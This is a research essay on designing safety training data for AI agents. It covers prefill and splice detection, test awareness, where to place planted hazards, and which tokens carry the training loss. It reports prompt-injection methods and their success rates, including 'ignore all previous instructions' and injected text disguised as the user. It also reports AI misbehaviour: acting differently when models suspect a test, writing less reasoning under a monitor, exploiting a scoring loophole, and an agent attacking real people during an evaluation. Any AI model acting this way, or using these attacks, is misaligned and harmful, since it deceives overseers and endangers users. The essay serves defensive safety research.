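A splice artifact matters only if the model can detect it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefills, which are passages inserted into a model's output that it did not write. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the beginning of its answer or an earlier turn.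 After the model continued, they asked it whether it had written all of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that argued against its preference, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion.

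To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 in Claude Opus 4.5, 6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no effect in Gemini 3 Flash. But across all eight models, the rewording had essentially no effect on whether the model went back to its own preference. Whether it did depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against that preference.

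The result is mildly reassuring because the models' actions depended on content, even though style affected what they noticed. But nobody had trained these models on data in which a change of style signalled the right response. Badly spliced hazards would be training data of that kind, and at least some models can already notice such changes.

In another experiment with 14 models and 2,772 test items, the team replaced one assistant turn in an existing conversation with text from elsewhere. Several models could tell the replacements from the originals at well above chance when asked. But when models were asked only to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An agent that doesn't mention an edit may therefore still be able to detect it.

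Results from agent trajectories are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of inserted histories in which the assistant had done something seriously wrong, but there were no genuine histories like these for comparison, so it may have been responding to the bad behaviour rather than the insertion. On coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the trajectories, including most of its own successful runs.

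Part of the apparent skill came from a software fault. When the testing software reloaded saved conversations, it added formatting tags to messages by GPT-5.2. The tags appeared in the raw requests but not in the transcript a person would normally read. Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often it claimed to have written them. A pipeline that saves a recording, edits one message and reloads it could easily introduce the same kind of trace.

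All these edits changed the assistant's own text, whereas most late hazards are in user messages or tool results. The findings therefore apply most directly to prefixes written by another model. They also suggest a partial remedy, because explicit detection fell when the model writing the insertions imitated examples of the target model's responses.

### Tests a developer can run

New trajectories from the same pipeline won't expose a shortcut, because they will contain the same traces. *AgentDoG2* builds its long benchmark with the engine that made its training data. It uses separate source recordings for the two, which prevents a guard from scoring well by memorising a recording, but both sets could still share the engine's patterns of style and placement. It also tests its guards on the older ATBench, which comes from a different engine at the same laboratory, and this gives a partial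 check.

Moving the hazard is the best-established test. Chen and colleagues varied its position in training and then measured both attacks and ordinary work, and the measurement of ordinary work revealed the problem. In a long trajectory, the developer can move the planted request to the start, middle or end of the invoice while keeping it at step 55. Moving it to a different step is also useful, but this tests depth as well, because it changes how much history the agent has read.

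A developer can check for traces of the edits by training a small classifier to tell edited trajectories from untouched ones, without showing it any harmful content. The developer removes the planted sentence from each edited invoice and a random sentence from each untouched one, so that the gap doesn't reveal which invoices were edited. If no trace remains, the classifier should be right about half the time. On 200 new trajectories, half of them edited, chance alone would rarely push its accuracy above 57%. A score of 80% would mean that the edit had left a trace elsewhere, perhaps in the formatting or the agent's next message. A score near 50% is less informative, because the classifier may be too weak or the trace may be in the sentence that the developer removed.

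The other two tests work best together. In one, the same pipeline inserts harmless passages, such as a payment note asking the customer to quote the invoice number. In the other, the same hazard appears in a spliced form and a native one. For the native form, the developer puts the poisoned invoice in the mailbox before the run begins and lets the agent open it in the normal course of work. Suppose these were the percentages of runs in which the trained agent became suspicious of the note:

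| | Native | Spliced |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless note | 2 | 30 |
| Harmful note | 60 | 95 |

In this invented example, splicing alone adds 28 points for a harmless note and 35 for a harmful one, and the agent would miss four in ten hazards in a real mailbox. A developer who compared only untouched recordings (2%) with spliced hazards (95%) would not see this and would conclude that the agent was excellent at spotting harm, which is why all four cells are necessary.

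For the harmful notes, the developer should also count how often the agent obeys, since it can act safely without voicing any suspicion.

Wang and colleagues published tests similar to both of these, using the assistant's own text. Insertions that agreed with the model's preference served as the harmless ones. They also compared the same argument in the model's own wording and in another model's, which resembles comparing native and spliced hazards. Applying either test to tool results late in a trajectory is a proposal.

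A developer could also ask the trained model where the edit is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses such a prompt with Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of the response, suggests signs such as an abrupt change of style, and requires a verdict. The wording matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, warning a model about prefills in advance made it detect more of them but also raise more false alarms.

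### Models that recognise tests as tests

Even if no single passage stands out, a model may notice that the whole scenario is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, covered this in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026). The report concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

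*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

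This makes one worry about training data more plausible. If a model almost always considers that it may be in a test when it meets a staged hazard, training could teach it to be careful when it suspects a test rather than when it meets a hazard. The whole scenario would then act as the cue, as a splice artifact can.

But the 96% doesn't show that this happens. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and ifeng gives no comparable figure for ordinary work, where the model might wonder just as often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about monitoring deployed agents by having another model review their actions and reasoning. It doesn't compare models trained on realistic and unrealistic hazards.

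An agent's behaviour may also depend less on knowing that it is being tested than on guessing what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six OpenAI models tested did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

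An agent may therefore try harder to get around the access error at step 55 if it thinks the error is a test of persistence. If a staged hazard is too obvious, the agent can instead work out that the task is about safety. It then practises being careful when the purpose is plain, which it rarely will be in a real accounting job.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempts agents to cheat, to which the experimenter added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be another effect of the model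 knowing the benchmark's purpose.

The same post gives an example of good behaviour that may not extend beyond recognisable tests. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of such temptations, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental loophole in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The author calls the work very tentative, and one task cannot establish a pattern. The task is still a useful model for a test because nobody had planted the loophole as bait.

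Models can also make the opposite mistake. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task, trying to compromise them through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

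So a training example should teach the agent to leave the ledger alone whether or not it thinks the invoice is real. Checking only the final action isn't enough, since the agent may have been careful only because it suspected a test. A developer could read the reasoning in the safe runs and drop those where the agent acted safely because of that suspicion. Dropping every run that mentions a test would be riskier, because the agent might learn to suspect a test without saying so.

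## How should the depth and position of hazards vary?

Hazards should appear at many depths, including the first few steps, and the training set should also contain long runs with no hazard. Placing every hazard late would give the agent no practice with hazards in the early steps, where planted instructions have succeeded most often in the available experiments. Most of the evidence on how to vary depth comes from teaching models to find facts in long documents or to finish long tasks, and its transfer to safety is untested.

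### Choosing a distribution of depths

A developer can draw hazard depths from any distribution. The simplest choice is a single fixed depth. A uniform distribution makes every depth in a range equally likely. A log-uniform distribution makes every doubling equally likely, so as many hazards fall between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens as between 32,000 and 64,000. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the share of hazards deeper than $d$ is

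$$\frac{b-d}{b-a}\ \text{(uniform)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\ln(b/d)}{\ln(b/a)}\ \text{(log-uniform)}.$$

Between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, uniform sampling puts about half the hazards beyond 32,000 tokens, and log-uniform sampling puts one sixth there.

Placing hazards deeper requires longer episodes, so fewer fit in the same number of training tokens. With 100 million tokens, you can have 25,000 episodes of 4,000 tokens, but only about 1,670 of 60,000. The table shows what the same number of tokens yields under each distribution if every episode ends soon after its hazard.

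| Hazard depth in tokens | Average episode | Episodes | Hazards before 2,000 | Hazards beyond 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 60,000 | 60,000 | 1,670 | 0 | 1,670 |
| Uniform, 1,000 to 64,000 | 32,500 | 3,080 | 49 | 1,560 |
| Log-uniform, 1,000 to 64,000 | 15,100 | 6,600 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The log-uniform set has about 70% as many deep hazards as the uniform set and more than twenty times as many shallow ones. Only one-sixth of its hazards are deep, which makes it look weaker at depth than it is, because short episodes use few tokens and leave more for long ones. Token counts also understate the compute long episodes need, since a standard model compares each token with all the tokens before it.

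Work on reading long documents gives some support for a spread of depths. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, trained a model to answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared two kinds of training set, each with a budget of five billion tokens, in which 84% and 24% of the examples had at least 100,000 tokens. Training on the second, more varied kind gave scores 1.3, 0.1 and 1.7 points higher on three versions of the task, even though the tests used long documents.

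Differences this small may be noise. When the same team replaced 20% of the training data with short examples, the score on long documents fell by 2.1 points, but replacing 40% lowered it by only 0.7. The varied set also started at about 32,000 tokens, so the experiment didn't test what very short examples would add. It does suggest that concentrating examples near the target length has little benefit. The final model also averaged 53.8% on documents of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, lengths it had never trained on, compared with 28.8% for the original model. If safety training generalised in the same way, the deepest training hazards wouldn't need to be as deep as the deepest ones in real use.

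A developer can also give deep examples more weight rather than make more of them. In *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied training on ordinary text in 16,000-token sequences. Many documents are short and share a sequence with others, so 72.6% of the loss fell on tokens with fewer than 4,000 tokens of their own document before them. They sorted tokens into buckets by depth, each twice as wide as the last, and gave the rarer deep buckets extra weight. This raised the share of the loss beyond 4,000 tokens only from 27.4% to 30.3%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's score on NoLiMa, a test of finding facts without relying on matching words, rose from 30.7% to 36.4% at lengths within the training range and from 14.3% to 20.8% beyond it. Apparently nobody has published a test of this method with refusals or planted instructions.

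### Depth, length and distance to the decision

An episode's total length is easy to confuse with its hazard's depth. The distance between the hazard and the decision it affects also matters. For example, a poisoned invoice might contain an instruction to email the ledger immediately, which affects the agent's next decision, or an instruction to copy the agent's final report to an outside address, which affects a decision at step 59, when the agent writes the report.

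| Episode | Steps before the hazard | Steps from hazard to decision | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 55: email the ledger now | 54 | 1 | 60 |
| The same, in a longer job | 54 | 1 | 200 |
| Step 10: copy the final report | 9 | 49 | 60 |
| Step 55: copy the final report | 54 | 4 | 60 |

The first two episodes give the agent the same decision, because it can't see how many steps remain. The last two differ in both depth and distance, so either could explain a difference in the agent's behavior. To change depth alone, the developer would have to move the report as well, keeping it four steps after the invoice.

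*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) has a useful procedure for measuring the distance between the step at which an injected instruction first enters the agent's context and any later step at which the agent obeys it. The experimenters replay a recorded run up to the first of these steps, check that the prompt is identical to the original, and let the agent continue several times. Any differences between the continuations therefore arise after the agent has received the instruction. Recording when the agent obeys in each continuation would show how long an instruction remains dangerous.

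Studies of long documents separate the effects of length and position by testing combinations of the two. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) crosses four context lengths with ten positions for the key passage. Three models made less use of the passage as the context grew, and did best when it was in the final tenth. *LongGuard* (2026) tests guard models in a similar way, with harmful text at five positions in contexts of 256 to 32,768 words. Its control fills the whole context with copies of the harmful text. If a guard fails there, length itself is the problem, because no harmless text hides the harm.

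Matched pairs require fewer resources. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) expanded 694 short texts to about 4,000 words each and tested defences against planted instructions on both versions. An agent developer could make a similar pair from the invoice recording by placing the same hazard after all 54 steps in one version and after only the last five steps in the other. The short version would need to keep the user's original request and any facts that the later steps rely on.

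### Why length should not predict danger

Suppose the ordinary training tasks all end within 20 steps, while every hazard comes at step 55. Any history longer than 20 steps then means a hazard is coming. The agent could lower its training loss by becoming wary at step 21, and would have no reason to be careful at step 3. The developer can prevent this by including long runs without hazards and short runs with them.

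Matching the total lengths isn't quite enough. Suppose every run has 60 steps and exactly one hazard, placed uniformly at random. If the agent reaches step $k$ without meeting it, the chance that it comes at that step is $1/(61-k)$. This is 1.7% at step 1, 17% at step 55 and 100% at step 60. If a share $f$ of the runs have no hazard, the chance becomes

$$\frac{(1-f)/60}{f+(1-f)(61-k)/60}.$$

When half the runs have no hazard, this chance rises only from 0.8% at the first step to 1.6% at the last, so hazard-free runs greatly weaken the cue. It is unknown whether an agent would learn such a subtle pattern, but Chen and colleagues found that a model readily learned a cruder one, which was to ignore whatever came last.

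In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to finding facts. They put a key passage of about 128 tokens at a random place in each context and spread the context lengths evenly from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens to prevent a bias towards any length. They also kept some short examples. On three retrieval tests, the model's average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9, and the gap between positions shrank from 56.2 points to 13.9. But the comparison is with the model before it was trained on more than a million new examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to random placement alone.

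*LongCrafter* (2026) compares training datasets. Models trained on its data found the right document almost every time, wherever it was among 20 candidates. For models trained on two other datasets, accuracy fell to about 71% and 40% as the document moved later. The datasets differ in more than the position of the evidence, and none of the tests required a model to refuse or ignore anything.

### Early steps and late fields in ToolHazard

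The best evidence against placing every hazard late comes from *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a study of planted instructions. Language models wrote small simulated systems, such as a hospital's billing software, and long tasks to do in them. An attacker model looks for free-text fields that one tool can change and another can read. It watches an agent do the task without an attack, keeps the fields that the agent read, and adds an instruction to one of them. Programs then check the system's final state to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's task or both. The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 systems, and tasks average 15.6 steps.

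GPT-5 obeyed a plain "ignore all previous instructions" attack about 1% of the time, but 59% of the time when the text was disguised as a message from the user and included a ready-made tool call. Mou and colleagues used this second wording to test position, placing the instruction in the first field the agent would read, the second, or a random one. The attack consistently succeeded more often when the agent read the instruction earlier.

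One possible reason is that agents don't always reach the later instructions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios at each depth. Attacks succeeded in 60% of trials when the injected instruction was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and never in the fourth or fifth. But each task needed only three tool calls, and in 13 of the 20 trials with the instruction in the second result, the agent finished before reaching it. When the agent did reach the instruction, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 trials at the first result, 4 of 7 at the second, and 2 of 7 at the third. Success may really decline with depth, but there are too few trials to tell.

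Mou and colleagues' attacker avoids most of this problem by choosing only fields that the agent read in the clean run. The agent may still take a different route once there is an attack. An early instruction also stays in the history longer, which gives the agent more chances to obey it, and early fields may be more persuasive places for an instruction. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a code repository's README or TODO file as when it was in another location. It also checks whether the agent retrieved the planted text, which any comparison of depths should do.

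Position within a tool result had the opposite effect. Mou and colleagues put the instruction in the last writable field, the second to last or a random one, and it succeeded more often in later fields. *LongPIBench* (2026) found a similar effect in long documents, where moving the instruction from the front to the end of a code-review input raised its success rate from 53% to 87%.

These findings are compatible. An agent first reads a planted instruction in the newest tool result, whether that is at step 3 or step 13. Moving the instruction to a later step therefore adds history before it but doesn't make it less recent, while moving it to a later field in the result puts it closer to the agent's next action.

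If every hazard in the training set came late, the agent would therefore get the least practice where these attacks seem to work best. A real attacker would also benefit from choosing early fields. The agents in SODA were also least safe when a harmful user request was their first task. The developer still needs late hazards to train against other failures, such as forgetting a rule from the start of the run. The developer should also vary which field within a message contains the hazard, even if the last field is the most dangerous, because always using the last one can teach the agent a shortcut.

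*ToolHazard* provides little evidence about very late hazards, though, because its longest training runs stop at 32,000 tokens, which the invoice agent would reach at about step 32.

### What training on ToolHazard achieved

For training, Mou and colleagues built 300 tasks in 60 other systems and combined them with six attack wordings. After removing faulty examples and attacks that the agent would never see, they had 1,040 of the original 1,800 combinations. They used 711 for supervised fine-tuning on successful runs without an attack, which taught the agent to do the work. The other 329 went into reinforcement learning with attacks present, with the reward

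$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}}.$$

The first term measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and the second measures how much of the attacker's task it completed. An agent that does nothing earns 0, and so does one that completes both tasks. Only an agent that completes the user's task and none of the attacker's earns 1.

The table gives the percentage of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The row for reinforcement learning on clean tasks shows what the agent gained from practice alone.

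| Model | Training | ToolHazard tasks | ToolHazard attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 38.2 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 14.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 67.3 | 29.9 | 37.9 | 14.7 |
| | Fine-tuning, then clean tasks | 68.9 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| | Fine-tuning, then attacks | 70.7 | 22.8 | 41.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 67.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 29.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 74.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 27.8 |
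| | Fine-tuning, then clean tasks | 73.9 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 27.1 |
| | Fine-tuning, then attacks | 75.9 | 18.1 | 52.1 | 18.3 |

The full training halved the rate of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B in ToolHazard's own benchmark, but nearly all of that improvement also came from clean practice. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, clean practice barely helped, and training with attacks lowered the attack success rate by another 9 points. Clean practice made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable on ToolHazard, perhaps because the model became better at completing the attacker's tasks along with the user's. Adding attacks to the training more than reversed that increase in vulnerability.

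In a separate test, Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three attack wordings and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, close to the 25.5% they got by training on all six. But training on clean data alone lowered it to 28.8%, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to new attacks than the full drop suggests.

The study doesn't compare agents trained on early hazards with agents trained on late ones. Its attacker prioritizes the earliest usable fields, so most of the training hazards were probably early. The data for such a comparison would be cheap to build, since each attack costs about five cents once the system and task exist.

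### Starting with short episodes

In reinforcement learning, developers often cap the number of steps in a run. A *horizon curriculum* starts with a low cap and raises it during training. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) proposed one such method, and Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, used another to train web agents. They wanted the agent to learn to finish tasks before it had enough steps to explore, because an agent given extra steps too early can learn to click links aimlessly.

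A weak agent also learns little from long runs. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, describes early runs in which the agent goes wrong and then takes many more poor actions. A low cap on run length removes those actions, which saves computation and concentrates training on decisions the agent can improve. In *h1* (2025), a model trained only on long chains of school maths problems didn't improve on long chains at all, because it lacked a useful training signal. With a curriculum that gradually lengthened the chains, its accuracy on chains of five problems rose from 3.6% to 9.8%.

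Raising the cap forever doesn't help. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained agents with different fixed caps on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, caps between 30 and 60 steps gave about the same success rate, while the cost of each run continued to grow. They therefore set the cap from the agent's own record. If $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of its recent successful runs finish, the cap changes at each training step as

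$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10),$$

within fixed limits. The cap can fall as well as rise. The table gives average success rates in percent on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of tool calls over several turns, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Cap on steps | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Always 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
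| Raised in stages, 15 to 50 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily, 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Adaptive | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

Raising the cap steadily beat both fixed caps in every column, but raising it in stages did worse than a fixed cap of 50 on AppWorld with the larger model, and did worst of all on BFCL with the smaller one. So starting short doesn't reliably help, and the results depend on how the cap is raised. These scores all measure task completion, not safety.

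The argument for starting with short trajectories is strongest when the agent has to produce its own history. If the invoice agent tends to lose track of its task by step 30, it will seldom reach a hazard at step 55 in a useful state. When training starts from a fork point in a recorded run, the first 54 steps are already there and the agent has only a few left to take. As long as it sometimes obeys the planted instruction and sometimes doesn't, its attempts can earn different rewards from the beginning of training, so there is much less reason to start short.

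A cap can also stop runs before they reach the hazards that training is supposed to prepare the agent for. If 90% of the agent's successful runs finish within 35 steps, the adaptive rule settles at a cap of about 45, so no run from the start of the task reaches a hazard at step 55. Zhang and colleagues also give no reward to a run that hits the cap before finishing. In safety training, this might teach an agent to skip a check or a question to the user to save steps.

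If the last stage of training contains only long episodes, the agent may lose some of what it learned about early hazards. A developer could avoid this by drawing hazard positions from a log-uniform range and raising only its upper end as training proceeds, for example from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, while leaving the lower end at 1,000. The share of hazards within the first 4,000 tokens would then fall from all of them to a third. To find out whether moving from shorter to longer episodes helps, the developer could train a second copy of the agent on the same episodes in random order.

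## Which tokens of a long trajectory should carry the training loss?

Most of the loss should probably fall on the agent's response to the hazard, especially its opening and the tokens that choose an action. If every agent token counts equally, the response to one late hazard makes up about 1% of the loss, and the rest teaches the agent to keep working. Apparently nobody has directly compared the options on late hazards, so the evidence comes from attacks spread over a few turns, from chat models and from coding agents.

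### Masks and weights

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be all the tokens of a trajectory, including user messages and tool results. The supervised loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j\, w_j \log \pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j\, w_j}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $j$ given the tokens before it. The *loss mask* $m_j$ is 1 if the model is trained to predict that token and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much the token counts in the loss. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still uses a masked tool result to predict later tokens.

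Developers normally mask user messages and tool results, because the agent never has to write them. Of the 54,000 tokens before the hazard in the invoice run, the agent wrote 5,400. Suppose the user then asks the agent to relabel a payment, and the right response is a 60-token refusal. If each refusal token has weight $w$ and every other agent token has weight 1, the refusal's share of the total weight is

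$$\frac{60w}{5{,}400 + 60w}.$$

With even weights on all unmasked tokens, the refusal makes up 1.1% of the total loss weight. Giving its tokens a weight of 20 raises this share to 18%, and a weight of 90 raises it to half. If tool results were not masked, an evenly weighted refusal would make up only 0.1%.

These shares don't directly measure how much the model learns from each part, because a token to which it already assigns high probability has little effect on its parameters. Suppose the ordinary tokens have an average loss of 0.1 and the refusal tokens an average of 2. The refusal would then account for 18% of the loss if all tokens were weighted equally, and 82% if the refusal tokens had a weight of 20. A developer should therefore measure the losses before choosing a weight.

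The loss's denominator also affects how much each trajectory influences training. Dividing by each trajectory's own total weight, as above, gives every trajectory equal influence. If the developer instead averages over all trained tokens in a batch, the invoice run counts 91 times as much as a short example with a 60-token refusal.

### All turns, the last turn or separate pairs

The developer can train on every agent turn in a single pass, train on the final turn alone, or split the trajectory into pairs, each with one turn and the history before it. The table compares these options for the invoice run, which ends with the refusal.

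| | Every agent turn | Final turn only | Separate pairs for all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens | 5,460 | 60 | 5,460 |
| Refusal's share of the weight | 1.1% | 100% | 1.8% if each pair counts equally |
| Tokens the model processes | 54,060 | 54,060 | 1,490,460 |
| Lesson about the benign steps | Imitate them all | None directly | Imitate the ones the developer keeps |

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single pass takes much less computation than separate pairs. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so one pass over the trajectory gives the loss for every turn. With separate pairs, the model has to process the early steps again for each later turn, which multiplies the tokens in this example by about 28. Training on the final turn alone saves little computation,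 since the model still has to process the whole history.

Separate pairs are useful when a single pass can't reproduce what the agent saw, such as when the software compacted the history halfway through. They also allow a target that differs from what the agent did. If the agent should have checked a recipient at step 30 but sent the email instead, a pair can teach the check even though the recording continues with the email sent. A developer can limit the compute needed by choosing only a few pairs, such as the refusal and five ordinary steps.

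Preference training largely avoids this choice, because its loss covers only the tokens after the fork.

Training on every turn assumes that every turn is worth imitating. Lauffer and colleagues tested this assumption with coding agents. A student model started each task, and a stronger expert model took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept only the runs that solved the task and normally masked the student's turns, so the student learned only from the expert's.

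This raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, from 31.2% to 40.0% of tasks solved. When the loss also covered the student's own turns, the score rose only to 31.8%. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 17% on a related test with or without the mask.

Some successful runs were also poor examples. The researchers removed any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. In the 32B experiment, these made up 3.6% of the runs, but keeping them lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. With the smaller student, keeping them lowered the score from 17% to 11%, below the student's 13.3% before training.

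An invoice run can likewise reach step 55 without harm and still include pointless searches or lucky guesses, and imitating all 54 earlier steps would teach the model those too. These experiments measured coding skill, so it is unclear how much of the effect would carry over to refusals.

### How ordinary work can weaken refusal

Training on the prefix may be harmful even when the work in it is good. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, with no safety examples, and then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the percentages of harmful coding tasks that the models carried out and refused.

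| Model | Carried out, before | Carried out, after | Refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 66.1 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3 | 72.4 | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 86.0 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2 | 77.8 | 19.9 | 3.2 |

After training, every model carried out more harmful coding tasks and refused fewer. On web browsing, all three models tested carried out far more harmful tasks, but two of them also refused slightly more often. Part of the increase in harmful tasks completed probably comes from improved skill. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%, so it could finish harmful tasks that had previously been too hard. The fall in refusals on the coding tasks is better evidence that training on ordinary work weakened safety.

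The change shows up in the first few tokens. Before training, every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to openings that started on the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task. But its success on ordinary web tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%. (Their proposed remedy, PING, searches for opening phrases that cause fewer mistakes of this kind. It works when the agent is running and leaves the training loss alone.)

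A late-hazard example trained on every turn contains one refusal and 54 ordinary turns in which the model goes along with requests, as in the experiment's data. The experiment had no refusals, so adding one might be enough to prevent the damage. But if the refusal gets only 1.1% of the loss weight, it may be too small a correction. Masking the ordinary turns or giving the refusal more weight would reduce that risk.

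### Training only the last turn

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an example of final-turn training. Beam is an open-weight model for coding and agent work. To make the safety data, Reflection prompted a model with its safety policy and a request, then sampled several responses with written-out reasoning. A judge discarded responses that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so it no longer read like a recital of the policy, and Reflection removed the policy from the prompt before training.

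In multi-turn conversations, Reflection replaced only the last turn and trained only on that turn. The earlier turns could therefore contain violations, and the model learned to recover and refuse further harmful requests. Applying the loss to those turns too would have taught the model to imitate the violations. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses earlier turns mainly as context, in trajectories where a model repairs faulty code.

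With a final-turn mask, a developer can use some recordings they would otherwise throw away. Suppose the agent emailed bank details to the wrong supplier at step 30. *AgentDoG2* would screen out this recording, but the recording could still teach the agent to notice the mistake at step 55, tell the user and send nothing more. A training set of only flawless prefixes would give the agent no practice at recovering.

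We don't know how much the mask contributed to Beam's safety, because Reflection reports no version trained on every turn. The safety examples also made up only 1.6% of the supervised data for a separate "teacher" model, whose behaviour Reflection later combined with that of a more capable one.

The teacher also went through reinforcement learning, in which safety tasks had 5% of the weight. Most of these tasks were single requests, but some involved planted instructions or dangerous tool calls. On agent tasks, the judge saw the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action. Reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, relative to the supervised model. Combining the teachers then reversed much of this, lowering refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Over both stages,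 refusal of harmful requests rose by about 3.5%, and compliance with harmless ones fell by about 1.6%.

For an agent, the loss can cover both the refusal and the work that remains after it. If that work is five more invoice steps of 100 tokens each, the refusal still has 11% of the weight, ten times its share when the loss includes all 54 earlier steps. Including the later steps also gives the agent some practice at ordinary work, an ability that training on the refusal alone would not help preserve.

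### Correcting only what the model got wrong

ReDiR, Dai and colleagues' method for distributed hazards, goes further and chooses which tokens to train on based on the model's mistake. In one of their examples, a user asks for a helper function that returns half of a destructive command, then for another that returns the rest. In the last turn, the user asks the agent to combine the two halves and run the command.

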